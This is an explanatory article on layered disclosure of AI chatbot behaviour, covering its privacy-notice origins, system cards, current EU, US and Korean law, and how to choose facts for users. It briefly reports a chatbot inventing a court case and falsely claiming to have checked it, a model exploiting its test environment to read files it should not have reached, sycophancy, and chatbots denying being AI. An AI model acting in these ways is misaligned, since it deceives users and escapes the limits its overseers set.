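# Layered plain-language disclosure of AI behaviour and safety to users

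## What layered disclosure is and where it comes from

Layered disclosure means giving people information in stages, starting with a line or two, then a page or two, then a long technical document, so that readers can stop when they have enough. European data protection officials developed the method for privacy notices in the early 2000s. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish a similar set of documents to tell people what their systems do well, where they fail and what harm they can do.

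Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether two medicines are safe to take together. The screen shows a one-line warning, which Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." AI companies also publish much longer disclosures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model behind its chatbot Claude, is 212 pages long.

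Some of the information in those pages is directly relevant to a question about medicines. On page 4, Anthropic reports that when asked factual questions from memory, the model declines to answer less often than its predecessor did, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. On page 11, Anthropic states in a five-word sentence that quality differs between languages. A line like ChatGPT's is too short to include either fact, and hardly anyone with a quick question will look them up.

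### The three layers

The top layer is the short notice, a line or a few lines inside the product. Its advantage is that it reaches all users while they are using the product, but it can carry one or two facts at most. In practice, these notices tend to be vague. In February 2024 the notice in Hugging Chat, another chatbot, read "Generated content may be inaccurate or false", according to Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, a short page on the chatbot's design. In 2023 ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The programmer Simon Willison called that line clearly inadequate. ChatGPT had invented a court case and then, when questioned, claimed to have double-checked it in legal databases it could not access. A warning about inaccurate information does not prepare users for that. Apart from the product name, the wordings are also interchangeable.

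The layer after the notice is the summary page, which describes capabilities, limits, risks and safeguards in a page or two of plain language. It is for cautious users, journalists, parents and deployers, who have a reason to spend five minutes reading. A deployer is an organisation that uses the AI system in its own work or service, while the provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* does part of this job. OpenAI lists made-up quotations and references among the errors to expect, warns that a confident tone is no sign of a correct answer, and advises people to treat the output as a first draft. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* covers similar ground for Claude. Both are help pages about false answers, though, and a full summary page would also have to cover risks and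 safeguards. The short model reports on Anthropic's Transparency Hub come closer to a full summary.

The bottom layer is the full technical report, which gives test methods and results. Researchers, regulators, specialist journalists and the technical staff of large deployers read it, but even they do not read all of it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the web forum LessWrong, a regular reader of these reports says that Anthropic's June 2026 report is 319 pages long and admits to skipping parts.

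An invented chatbot, Osprey, makes the division of labour easier to see. Say that Osprey sometimes cites books and articles that do not exist. Its provider could tell people so at each depth (every figure here is invented):

- Short notice: "Osprey sometimes makes up books and articles. Look them up before you use them."
- Summary page: a paragraph explaining that in the provider's tests 6 in 100 references led to nothing real, that web search brought this down to 1 in 100, and that law and medicine came out worst.
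- Full report: the 2,000 test questions, the rule graders used to call a reference fake, the version of the model, results by subject and language, and the weak points of the test.

The notice is enough for a student. A librarian deciding whether to put Osprey on the library's website, and so become a deployer, needs the paragraph. Someone who doubts the figure of 6 in 100 needs the test itself. The three texts give the same fact in different levels of detail, so they can become inconsistent if the provider reruns the test and updates only one of them.

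### From privacy notices to system cards

The model for layered disclosure is a European document on personal data, the Article 29 Working Party's *Stellungnahme 10/2004 zu einheitlicheren Bestimmungen über Informationspflichten* (2004), known in English as Opinion 10/2004. The Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, adopted it on 25 November 2004. From 1995 EU law obliged organisations to tell people who was collecting their data and why. Opinion 10/2004 cites two problems with how they did this. Many left the information out: in a 2003 survey only 37% of companies said they told people who was responsible for the data, and 46% said they told them the purpose. Online notices, on the other hand, were long and full of legal and technical terms.

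The Working Party did not start from nothing. Data protection commissioners meeting in Sydney had already asked for notices in simple, direct language that put first what people most need to know. A workshop in Berlin in March 2004 then suggested splitting the information into layers. The opinion turned this into a scheme of three:

- The short notice tells people who is responsible and for what purpose, adds anything else that fairness requires them to know in advance, and points to where they can find more. On a phone screen it can be shorter still, and sometimes a pictogram will do.
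- The condensed notice covers everything the EU directive requires, including who receives the data, what rights people have and whom to contact. The Working Party wanted it in the form of a table, to make comparison easier.
- The full notice meets every further requirement of national law.

A legal concession made the scheme usable by requiring the layers to satisfy the law together rather than individually. A company could therefore post a short notice without fear that its brevity would itself be a breach. Government Technology reported at the time that consumers would lose no information, and EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, welcomed the model as "interesting and useful" in *EU model for proper privacy notification* (2004).

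The concession came on the condition that each layer still give people what they need for the decision they face at that point. By that standard, a short notice fails if it omits a fact that would have changed what the reader did, even if that fact appears deep in another document.

In 2004 there was little evidence that layered notices worked. The opinion mentions tests by Microsoft's internet service MSN in Germany and Hong Kong, in which people preferred layered notices to conventional ones, but people can like a notice without learning anything from it.

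In 2009, Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues designed a privacy "nutrition label", a standard grid that showed what a company did with each kind of data. They modelled it on the panel on American food packaging. Its appeal was that a reader who had learned to read one label could read them all and compare two side by side.

AI documentation developed separately, among engineers. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a structured document covering one trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. Model cards were short and in ordinary text, so in principle anyone could read them, but in practice they served specialists. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) found this in *Interactive Model Cards*, when they showed model documentation to ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. One thought the cards looked "a lot more like a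 summary of an academic paper". Another said a card would delight an engineer but might not delight a client. Crisan and colleagues also point out that a card depends on the developer to report accurately, and that developers often leave out important details such as unintended uses.

The model is only one part of the AI system a person uses. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. The other parts of an AI system include the interface, the filters that block some requests, the connections to search and other tools, and the monitoring. Much of the risk arises in these parts, which is the argument for publishing a system card. A system card is a provider's report on a released AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta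 with formally setting out the concept. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and Anthropic publishes them for its Claude models.

However, the name "system card" covers very different documents, so it is safer to judge one by its contents than by its title. Meta's 22 cards are summary pages that explain to general readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see and what users can adjust. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are full reports. People also confuse system cards with model cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review, calls the 212-page system card a "model card". Anthropic itself corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but four days later it referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card" in the same list of corrections.

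A company that writes a privacy notice is describing its own decisions, which it can look up. The provider of an AI system, by contrast, has to test the system to find out how it behaves, and the result is usually a rate with some uncertainty, for one version under certain conditions. This is much of the reason the bottom layer is so long and hard to shorten without making it false.

Layered disclosures also draw on separate documents called behaviour specifications, in which providers publicly state how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude. Anthropic (2026) says its training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that constitution. A summary page that copied its claims from a specification would describe only the behaviour the provider intended, and tests are needed to show how closely the model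 matches it.

Release notes are dated public notes on what changed in a new version of a product or model. The changelog at the front of many system cards instead lists the provider's corrections to the document. For example, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected charts that had the wrong model's name on them, though the model itself had not changed.

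### Identity, behaviour and explanation

People use "AI transparency" to mean at least three things: telling someone that they are dealing with an AI, telling them how that particular AI tends to behave, and explaining a single output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan application. Layered disclosure of AI behaviour and safety concerns the second.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested an identity label and a behaviour notice as banners above a chat window. The identity label read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The behaviour notice also said that the chatbot was AI, but added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." This describes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of whether they are right. People who saw the identity label rated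 the chatbot no differently from people who saw no banner. Those who saw the behaviour notice trusted it slightly less, but neither banner reliably weakened the influence of the chatbot's advice.

An experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also suggests that identity labels do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. Conversation with a chatbot raised people's support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a label identifying the chatbot as AI. In the labelled group, 97.8% remembered the label afterwards, so inattention cannot explain the result. Presumably most of them gained little from being told. A provider that only labels its chatbot as AI has therefore told users almost nothing about what to watch for.

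A general notice cannot explain what went wrong in a specific answer, and asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. OpenAI warns, for example, that ChatGPT may make up a reply when asked whether it wrote a particular essay.

### What a disclosure is for

A disclosure can serve three aims: better use of the product, informed choice between products, and public accountability. Each aim requires a different document and different evidence that the document works.

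Microsoft connects the Hugging Chat notice with appropriate reliance, which means acting on the system's output when it is right and not when it is wrong. Reliance is distinct from trust, which is what the user thinks of the system. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. Vague notices may not help much. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley (of the nutrition label), Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent already said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Participants disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to advice on checking results.

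People choosing between AI products need disclosures they can compare side by side, which is difficult at the moment. Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Microsoft published Transparency Notes, and Google relied mainly on model cards, with no common structure. They expect the lack of a standard to confuse organisations comparing products. The Working Party's table and the nutrition label were both attempts to make disclosures comparable, but AI has no settled equivalent. A notice could help people use Osprey better without helping them choose between Osprey and its competitors.

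Accountability is the purpose of disclosure that depends least on ordinary users reading it. In the Fable 5.1 report, Anthropic discloses that an outside tester saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. It also discloses that it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended model behaviour from very low to low. These facts do not help a user with a question about medicines, but they give journalists, researchers and regulators something to hold the company to later, even if no ordinary user opens the file. Low readership is therefore a serious objection to a short notice but a much weaker one to a full report. Accuracy under expert scrutiny matters more for the full report, which fails in its main purpose if outsiders cannot check it, however many people download it.

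## What the law requires users to be told

As of December 2026, the AI disclosure laws of the European Union, California, New York and South Korea require companies to tell ordinary users very little about how a chatbot behaves. Mostly, companies must tell people that they are dealing with an AI. They give information about accuracy, limits and risks to business customers and regulators, or put it in technical reports on their websites. A provider could comply with all of these laws without telling its users, in plain words, where its chatbot tends to go wrong.

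### Instructions for business customers in the EU

The EU amended its 2024 AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Official Journal published the amendments on 24 July, and they entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Their main change to the disclosure rules was to the timetable.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a proper account of how a system behaves. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including those for recruitment or credit scoring and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers. The provider must supply instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information". These must state the system's purpose, the accuracy it reached in tests and the circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health,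 safety and fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse, and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. The quoted wording is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

That list would make a good summary page, but the instructions go to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". A bank that buys a credit-scoring system gets the accuracy figures, but the loan applicant does not. Under Article 26, the bank must tell the applicant that it is using such a system. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some cases the applicant can also obtain an explanation of the decision under Article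 86, but neither article entitles the applicant to the instructions.

Article 13 does not apply yet either. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

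Article 13 sets no schedule for revising the instructions. The instructions must describe any changes the provider planned at the time of the original assessment. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers who learn that a system breaks the rules must correct or withdraw it and inform deployers where applicable. If a smaller change made the published accuracy figure wrong, the provider would presumably have to revise the instructions, since they must be correct, but the Act gives no deadline.

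Article 53 covers general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, and has applied since August 2025. A model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its "capabilities and limitations", and must keep it up to date. This updating duty is stronger than Article 13's, but the documentation again goes to businesses, and the public gets only a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

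### The EU duty to identify an AI

Article 50 covers disclosure to ordinary users. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The information must be clear and distinguishable, be given no later than the first interaction, and meet the accessibility rules that apply to the product. The requirement does not apply where it is obvious that the system is an AI, and some law enforcement systems are also exempt.

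The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duty began, but delayed formal adoption until the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines have since been adopted, according to the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

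The July text defines "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, and "distinguishable" as easy to tell apart from everything around it. A notice fails if people can easily miss it in normal use, for example because it sits in a manual, in the terms of use or under layers of menus. A layered notice under Article 50 therefore has to identify the AI in the top layer, whereas the layered privacy notices of 2004 could leave a required fact to a lower layer.

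The notice can be as short as "You are interacting with an AI system", which the Commission gives as an example of a plain-language label. It recommends placing such notices near the box where people type. It rejects "assistant" on its own as ambiguous. It also rejects "Services on this website use AI", which does not identify which part of the site is an AI, and "this system uses LLMs", which does not explain what using large language models means for the user. If children may use the system, the notice must suit their age.

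One prominent notice before a person's first interaction is usually enough, though elsewhere the guidelines call for one at the start of each session. Reminders are likely to be needed in riskier settings, such as health, legal or financial advice, AI companions, and conversations with people in distress. The Commission also tells providers to keep notices proportionate, because people stop noticing banners that appear too often.

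The July guidelines state explicitly that the chatbot must also identify itself when someone asks what it is. In March, *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) had criticised the law for giving little guidance on disclosure in live conversation. The paper's tests found that chatbots often fail to admit to being AI when playing a human character.

The provider is responsible for this notice no matter who deploys the system. If a library puts Osprey, the invented chatbot from the previous section, on its website unchanged, Osprey's provider must still make sure visitors know it is an AI. If the library trains Osprey further on its own material and launches the result under its own name, the library becomes a provider and takes on the duty for the new system. Neither could safely rely on the exception for systems that are obviously AI. The Commission limits that exception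 to cases with almost no doubt, and a chatbot open to the general public will have children and people unfamiliar with AI among its users.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Other parts of Article 50 cover machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, deepfakes, emotion recognition and some published text. Generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, but their providers got no extra time to tell users that they were dealing with an AI.

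The Commission says the identity notice should help people make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. But identity labels changed little in the experiments described earlier, and Article 50 does not require providers to add anything about the errors their chatbots make or to tell users when a chatbot's behaviour changes. If a new version of Osprey invented twice as many references as the old one, "You are interacting with an AI system" would still be true and would still meet the requirement.

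EU consumer law might fill some of the gap. The Commission points out that traders must not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, by what they claim or leave out, and must describe those characteristics clearly before a contract is made. If the provider sold Osprey as a research tool without disclosing that it produces fake references, a consumer authority could plausibly argue that this was a misleading omission. But that would depend on the facts, and the law gives a provider little help in deciding what to put in a notice.

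### California's two laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is about public reports on the most powerful models. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

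The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it releases the model. The report has to give:

- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the release date;
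- the languages and types of output the model supports;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. The framework is a separate public document that describes how the company handles such risks.

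The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a model materially contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised conduct such as cyberattacks, or escape from human control. The definition does not cover a chatbot flattering its users or making up court cases. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

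The developer must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but the Act does not require that an ordinary person be able to understand it. A developer may put the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card, and may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes, as far as it safely can, what it removed and why. The Act provides for a "short and plain statement" only in the form for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

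SB 53 has the clearest rule of these laws for when disclosures must be updated. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The Act does not define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough, so in effect each sets its own threshold. If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

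SB 243 is the California law that deals most directly with what users must be told, but it covers only companion chatbots. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), and it has applied since the start of 2026. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists the exclusions, including customer service bots, business tools and game characters that can discuss only the game. General-purpose chatbots are not on that list, so a provider like Osprey's would have to consider carefully whether people use its product for company.

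Under SB 243, the operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours of continuing interaction it must remind the user that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors and publish its protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Operators must report to the state annually from 1 July 2027.

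Of the disclosures these laws require, the suitability warning comes closest to telling users about a risk. It is the same for every companion chatbot, regardless of how well the chatbot behaves, and the operator never has to revise it after an update.

### New York, South Korea and the federal government

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, before California's. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though this opening notice is required at most once a day. If the interaction continues, operators must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The reminders go to adults as well as children. As in California, they are timed, and a change in the model does not trigger one.

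Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version closely follows California's SB 53 and requires large frontier developers to publish safety documents. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 developers are preparing for it but have no obligations under it yet.

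South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services based on generative AI, or on what the Act calls high-impact AI, must tell users so in advance and label generated content. Operators of high-impact systems, such as those in health care or hiring, must also prepare explanations of results and measures to protect users. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. The advance notice must disclose the use of AI, as in Europe, but does not have to describe how often the system fails.

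In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to restrain state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. It also singled out state laws that might force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which directly threatens laws like SB 53 that work mainly by compelling publication. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the states' duties stand until an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling displaces them. The order's plan for federal legislation spared state laws on child safety, which makes the parts of SB 243 about minors more secure.

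### Where the gap lies

The table compares the duties. "Plain language" means the law requires the notice to meet some standard of clarity, beyond being easy to see.

| Duty | Applies from | Addresses ordinary users? | Plain language? | Limits and risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No, deployers | Yes, for deployers | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
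| AI Act, Article 53 | 2 August 2025 | No, companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No, the public at large | No | Catastrophic risks only |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Yes | No | One fixed warning about minors |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No, the public at large | No | Catastrophic risks only |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Yes | No | No |
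| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes | No general standard | No |

No row has a full yes in all three of the last columns. Suppose people in Europe and California use Osprey, a hypothetical large frontier model, and 6 in 100 of its references are fake. Its provider must tell users in Europe that it is an AI, and must publish a report on its website for Californians about supported languages, intended uses and catastrophic risks. A student who is about to cite a book that does not exist has no legal right to be told how often Osprey's references are fake.

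### Should the law mandate disclosure at all?

Whether lawmakers should add that fact to the list is part of a much older argument about mandated disclosure.

The case for requiring disclosure by law starts with the weakness of voluntary reporting. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature accepted that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". It also argued that transparency helps accountability, competition and public trust. A company that voluntarily publishes bad news may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet, and a legal duty on both removes some of that risk. Disclosure laws are also easier to pass than most alternatives because they leave companies free to build what they like. In 2024, the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have regulated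 frontier models more heavily. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is among the most common and least successful forms of regulation. For it to work, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to present them honestly, and people have to notice, read, understand and then use them in a decision. Disclosure fails if any of these steps fails, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider find such failures everywhere, from mortgage papers to medical consent forms. In their view, shortening the forms doesn't solve the problem, because the decisions themselves are complicated and even good notices compete with all the others a person meets in a day. They also argue that mandating disclosure lets legislators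 say they have acted, which reduces pressure for stronger rules.

The European Commission says that terms of use often go unread, and in warning about overused banners it acknowledges that each added notice can weaken the rest. People notice labels that identify AI, but the labels don't make them harder to persuade. Tests of the kind of warning labels legislators propose have not been much more encouraging so far.

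One good reply from defenders of disclosure is that its failures come from bad design. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when the information fits into a choice people are already making, at the moment they make it. Their favourite example is the letter grade for hygiene that restaurants in Los Angeles County must display in the window. Early research credited the grades with a fall in food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the evidence in 2019 and found no convincing evidence of that effect. The argument about design is still a reason to test a notice before making it compulsory. Günther and colleagues make a related proposal for automated decisions such as loan refusals. The provider would state which conclusions people can and cannot draw from an explanation, rather than leaving them to work this out.

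Richard Craswell, another American law professor, gave the other reply in 2013, arguing that critics often apply the wrong test. Disclosures meant to help individual readers do fail if nobody understands them, but those meant to change what companies do over time can succeed with very few readers. The United States required food labels to list trans fats from 2006, for example, and many manufacturers changed their recipes, which helped even shoppers who never looked at a label.

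I think Craswell's distinction settles much of the dispute for AI, though not all in disclosure's favour.

The notices under Article 50 and the companion laws are meant for individual readers, so Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection applies directly to them. SB 53's reports can be effective if they are used by journalists, researchers and the state's Attorney General, who can seek penalties for violations. For this, outsiders need to be able to compare different developers' reports. The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the Act prescribes no common tests or format, and it lets each developer put the required facts anywhere in a system card that may run to hundreds of pages.

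## Choosing what to tell users

None of these laws specifies which facts users most need. A full report may hold hundreds of findings, while a summary page has room for perhaps ten. The provider therefore has to leave out nearly all of them, and good wording won't help users if the facts it keeps are useless to them.

### From a long report to a list of candidates

Providers arrange system cards by test, so the space a finding gets is a poor guide to how much it matters to users. For someone who writes to Claude in Welsh or Amharic, the five words about languages in the Claude Fable 5.1 card may be the most useful in the document. The first step is therefore to read the whole card and copy out every finding about behaviour an ordinary user could encounter, however brief the mention.

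The next step is to rewrite each finding as a sentence that covers what the user is doing, what goes wrong and what they could do instead. For Osprey, the invented chatbot, "reference validity: 94%" becomes "When you ask for sources, about 6 in 100 do not exist, so look them up." Some findings can't be rewritten this way. A score on a graduate physics exam, for example, gives most people nothing to do differently, so it stays in the full report for specialists.

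A technical report also has gaps, because it mostly covers the model and not the product around it. How long a company keeps conversations, for example, is a product decision. Whoever draws up the list will also need the privacy policy, incident records and complaints to customer support, which can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for.

### Three questions for each fact

Three questions then sort the candidates:

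1. Would knowing this change what a user does?
2. How bad is the harm, and how likely is it?
3. Do users already believe it?

The writer of a disclosure can roughly estimate how much good a fact does by multiplying the number of people who read it by the share who did not already know it, the share of those who act on it, and the chance and severity of the harm they avoid.

Suppose 1,000 students read that Osprey makes up references. If 70% of them did not know this, 30% of those start checking, and one in 20 of the checkers would otherwise have handed in a fake reference, the warning prevents about ten fake references (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05). Now suppose they read only that Osprey can make mistakes. In the survey by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 70% of people said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so this is news to 30% at most. If 5% of those start checking, the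 warning prevents less than one fake reference. Apart from the survey result, these numbers are invented, but the vaguer warning would prevent fewer fake references under most plausible numbers.

Because the terms multiply, a zero on any question excludes a fact. The test also ranks facts. Each new line takes attention from the others, so a fact has to do more good than the weakest one already on the list.

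The question about existing beliefs has to be about the specific fact. Someone can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not expect one to make up a book with a plausible title, author and year. The provider's staff have known about the problem for years, so they are poor judges of what users expect, and a short survey of users is a better guide.

Scoring a fact only for the average user can also mislead providers, because a small share of users can be a large number of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which came to more than a million of its around 800 million weekly users. Providers should also score each fact for the people most at risk. If only a small group needs a fact, providers can give that group its own message.

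The test has two weaknesses that better scoring won't fix. First, the provider does the scoring and has an interest in scoring embarrassing facts low. Publishing the rejected candidates and their scores in the full report would at least let outsiders challenge the scoring. Second, the test measures only practical benefit, and people may have a right to some facts they would never act on, such as who runs the service. Legal duties also override the test. In Europe, Osprey's provider has to show "You are interacting with an AI system" even though it scores low on the question about existing beliefs.

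### What existing documents leave out

Model cards are the best-studied documents of this kind, and developers often leave out facts that these questions would lead them to include. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

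That study is now mainly of historical interest, but a smaller, more recent one found much the same imbalance. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines with three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. From these they drew up a list of 43 things a model's documentation should explain. The guidelines covered almost all of them, the frameworks some, and the cards only a few.

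Almost all the cards gave the model's intended uses. Fewer gave its limits, such as which languages it supports, or unsuitable uses, such as fact-checking. Even the cards that discussed biases and weak performance lacked a thorough risk assessment, and only one reported on an audit. None discussed trade-offs between goals such as accuracy and fairness.

Ten cards is a small sample, and Puhlfürß and colleagues drew half of them from cards earlier researchers had praised, so typical cards may well be worse. The cards were also meant for developers choosing a model to build with. Neither study covers the big commercial chatbots. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the makers of those chatbots for openness.

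The imbalance arises because a developer knows what a model is for before testing it and can easily say so. Finding the limits takes work, and publishing them may put customers off. If a provider builds its summary page from existing documents, the page will probably have the same imbalance.

### What people ask for

Another way to choose is to ask people what they want to know. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, did this with 12 people in three focus groups, who helped to design a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI system. The participants asked for five kinds of information:

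- what data the system collects and what happens to it;
- which models it uses and how well they perform;
- who benefits;
- what the risks are and what the company is doing about them;
- who is responsible and how to report a problem.

One wanted the card to show immediately "how safe the product is and who certified it". They imagined using it when deciding whether to buy or sign up for something, often in a hurry, or when they needed someone to complain to.

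The researchers recruited participants through an internal mailing list at their own organisation, then through those participants' contacts. The 12 participants had a median age of 27.5, and only four took part as ordinary members of the public, alongside developers and compliance experts.

The researchers then tested a finished card on 235 people in the United States: 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the census by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one system and a full report about another. After reading each document, they wrote an email arguing for or against the system. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Two of the researchers rated the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used. Members of the public averaged 2.92 with the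 card and 1.91 with the report. They also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70% preferred it.

This is good evidence for shortening disclosures, but much weaker evidence about what to include. The card and the report covered the same topics, so the experiment could not show that these were the right ones. The right topics also depend on the user's task. Someone writing to a supermarket about its cameras needs arguments on both sides, whereas someone asking a chatbot about a rash mostly needs to know whether to believe the answer. Some participants also thought the card was too simple, including a developer who suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

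*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people about labels for AI models, similar to the EU's energy labels for washing machines. The labels graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use. Interviewees liked being able to take in the labels at a glance but wanted more detail. They suggested adding the cost of running the model, how recent the results were, and which tasks the model suited. Several misunderstood the technical terms. One thought "robustness" meant "that the model hallucinates very little", when it referred to resistance to deliberately altered images.

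Fourteen of the 16 interviewees were men, and nobody who applied was a complete novice. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks, and five interviewees had worked with at least one of them. If this group struggled with "robustness", the general public is unlikely to do better.

The interviewees also paid more attention to energy use after seeing it on a label than when describing their needs beforehand. Fischer and colleagues call this a nudge. The evidence is weak, because the interviewers asked directly about the properties on the label, but the effect is plausible. If a company lists four facts, readers are likely to assume that those are the only important ones.

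People are also unlikely to ask about problems they don't suspect. Neither study was about chatbots, so participants had no reason to ask for a warning about flattery. Their requests are most useful for catching things technical staff might overlook, such as a way to complain.

### The kinds of content

The summary page should include the system's strengths, because people who read only warnings can't tell when it is safe to go ahead. Strengths are also the content most likely to turn into advertising, so a reasonable rule is to include one only if a test supports it, and to put it next to the matching weakness. For example, Osprey's provider might write that Osprey is good at summarising text you paste in but much less reliable when it answers from memory.

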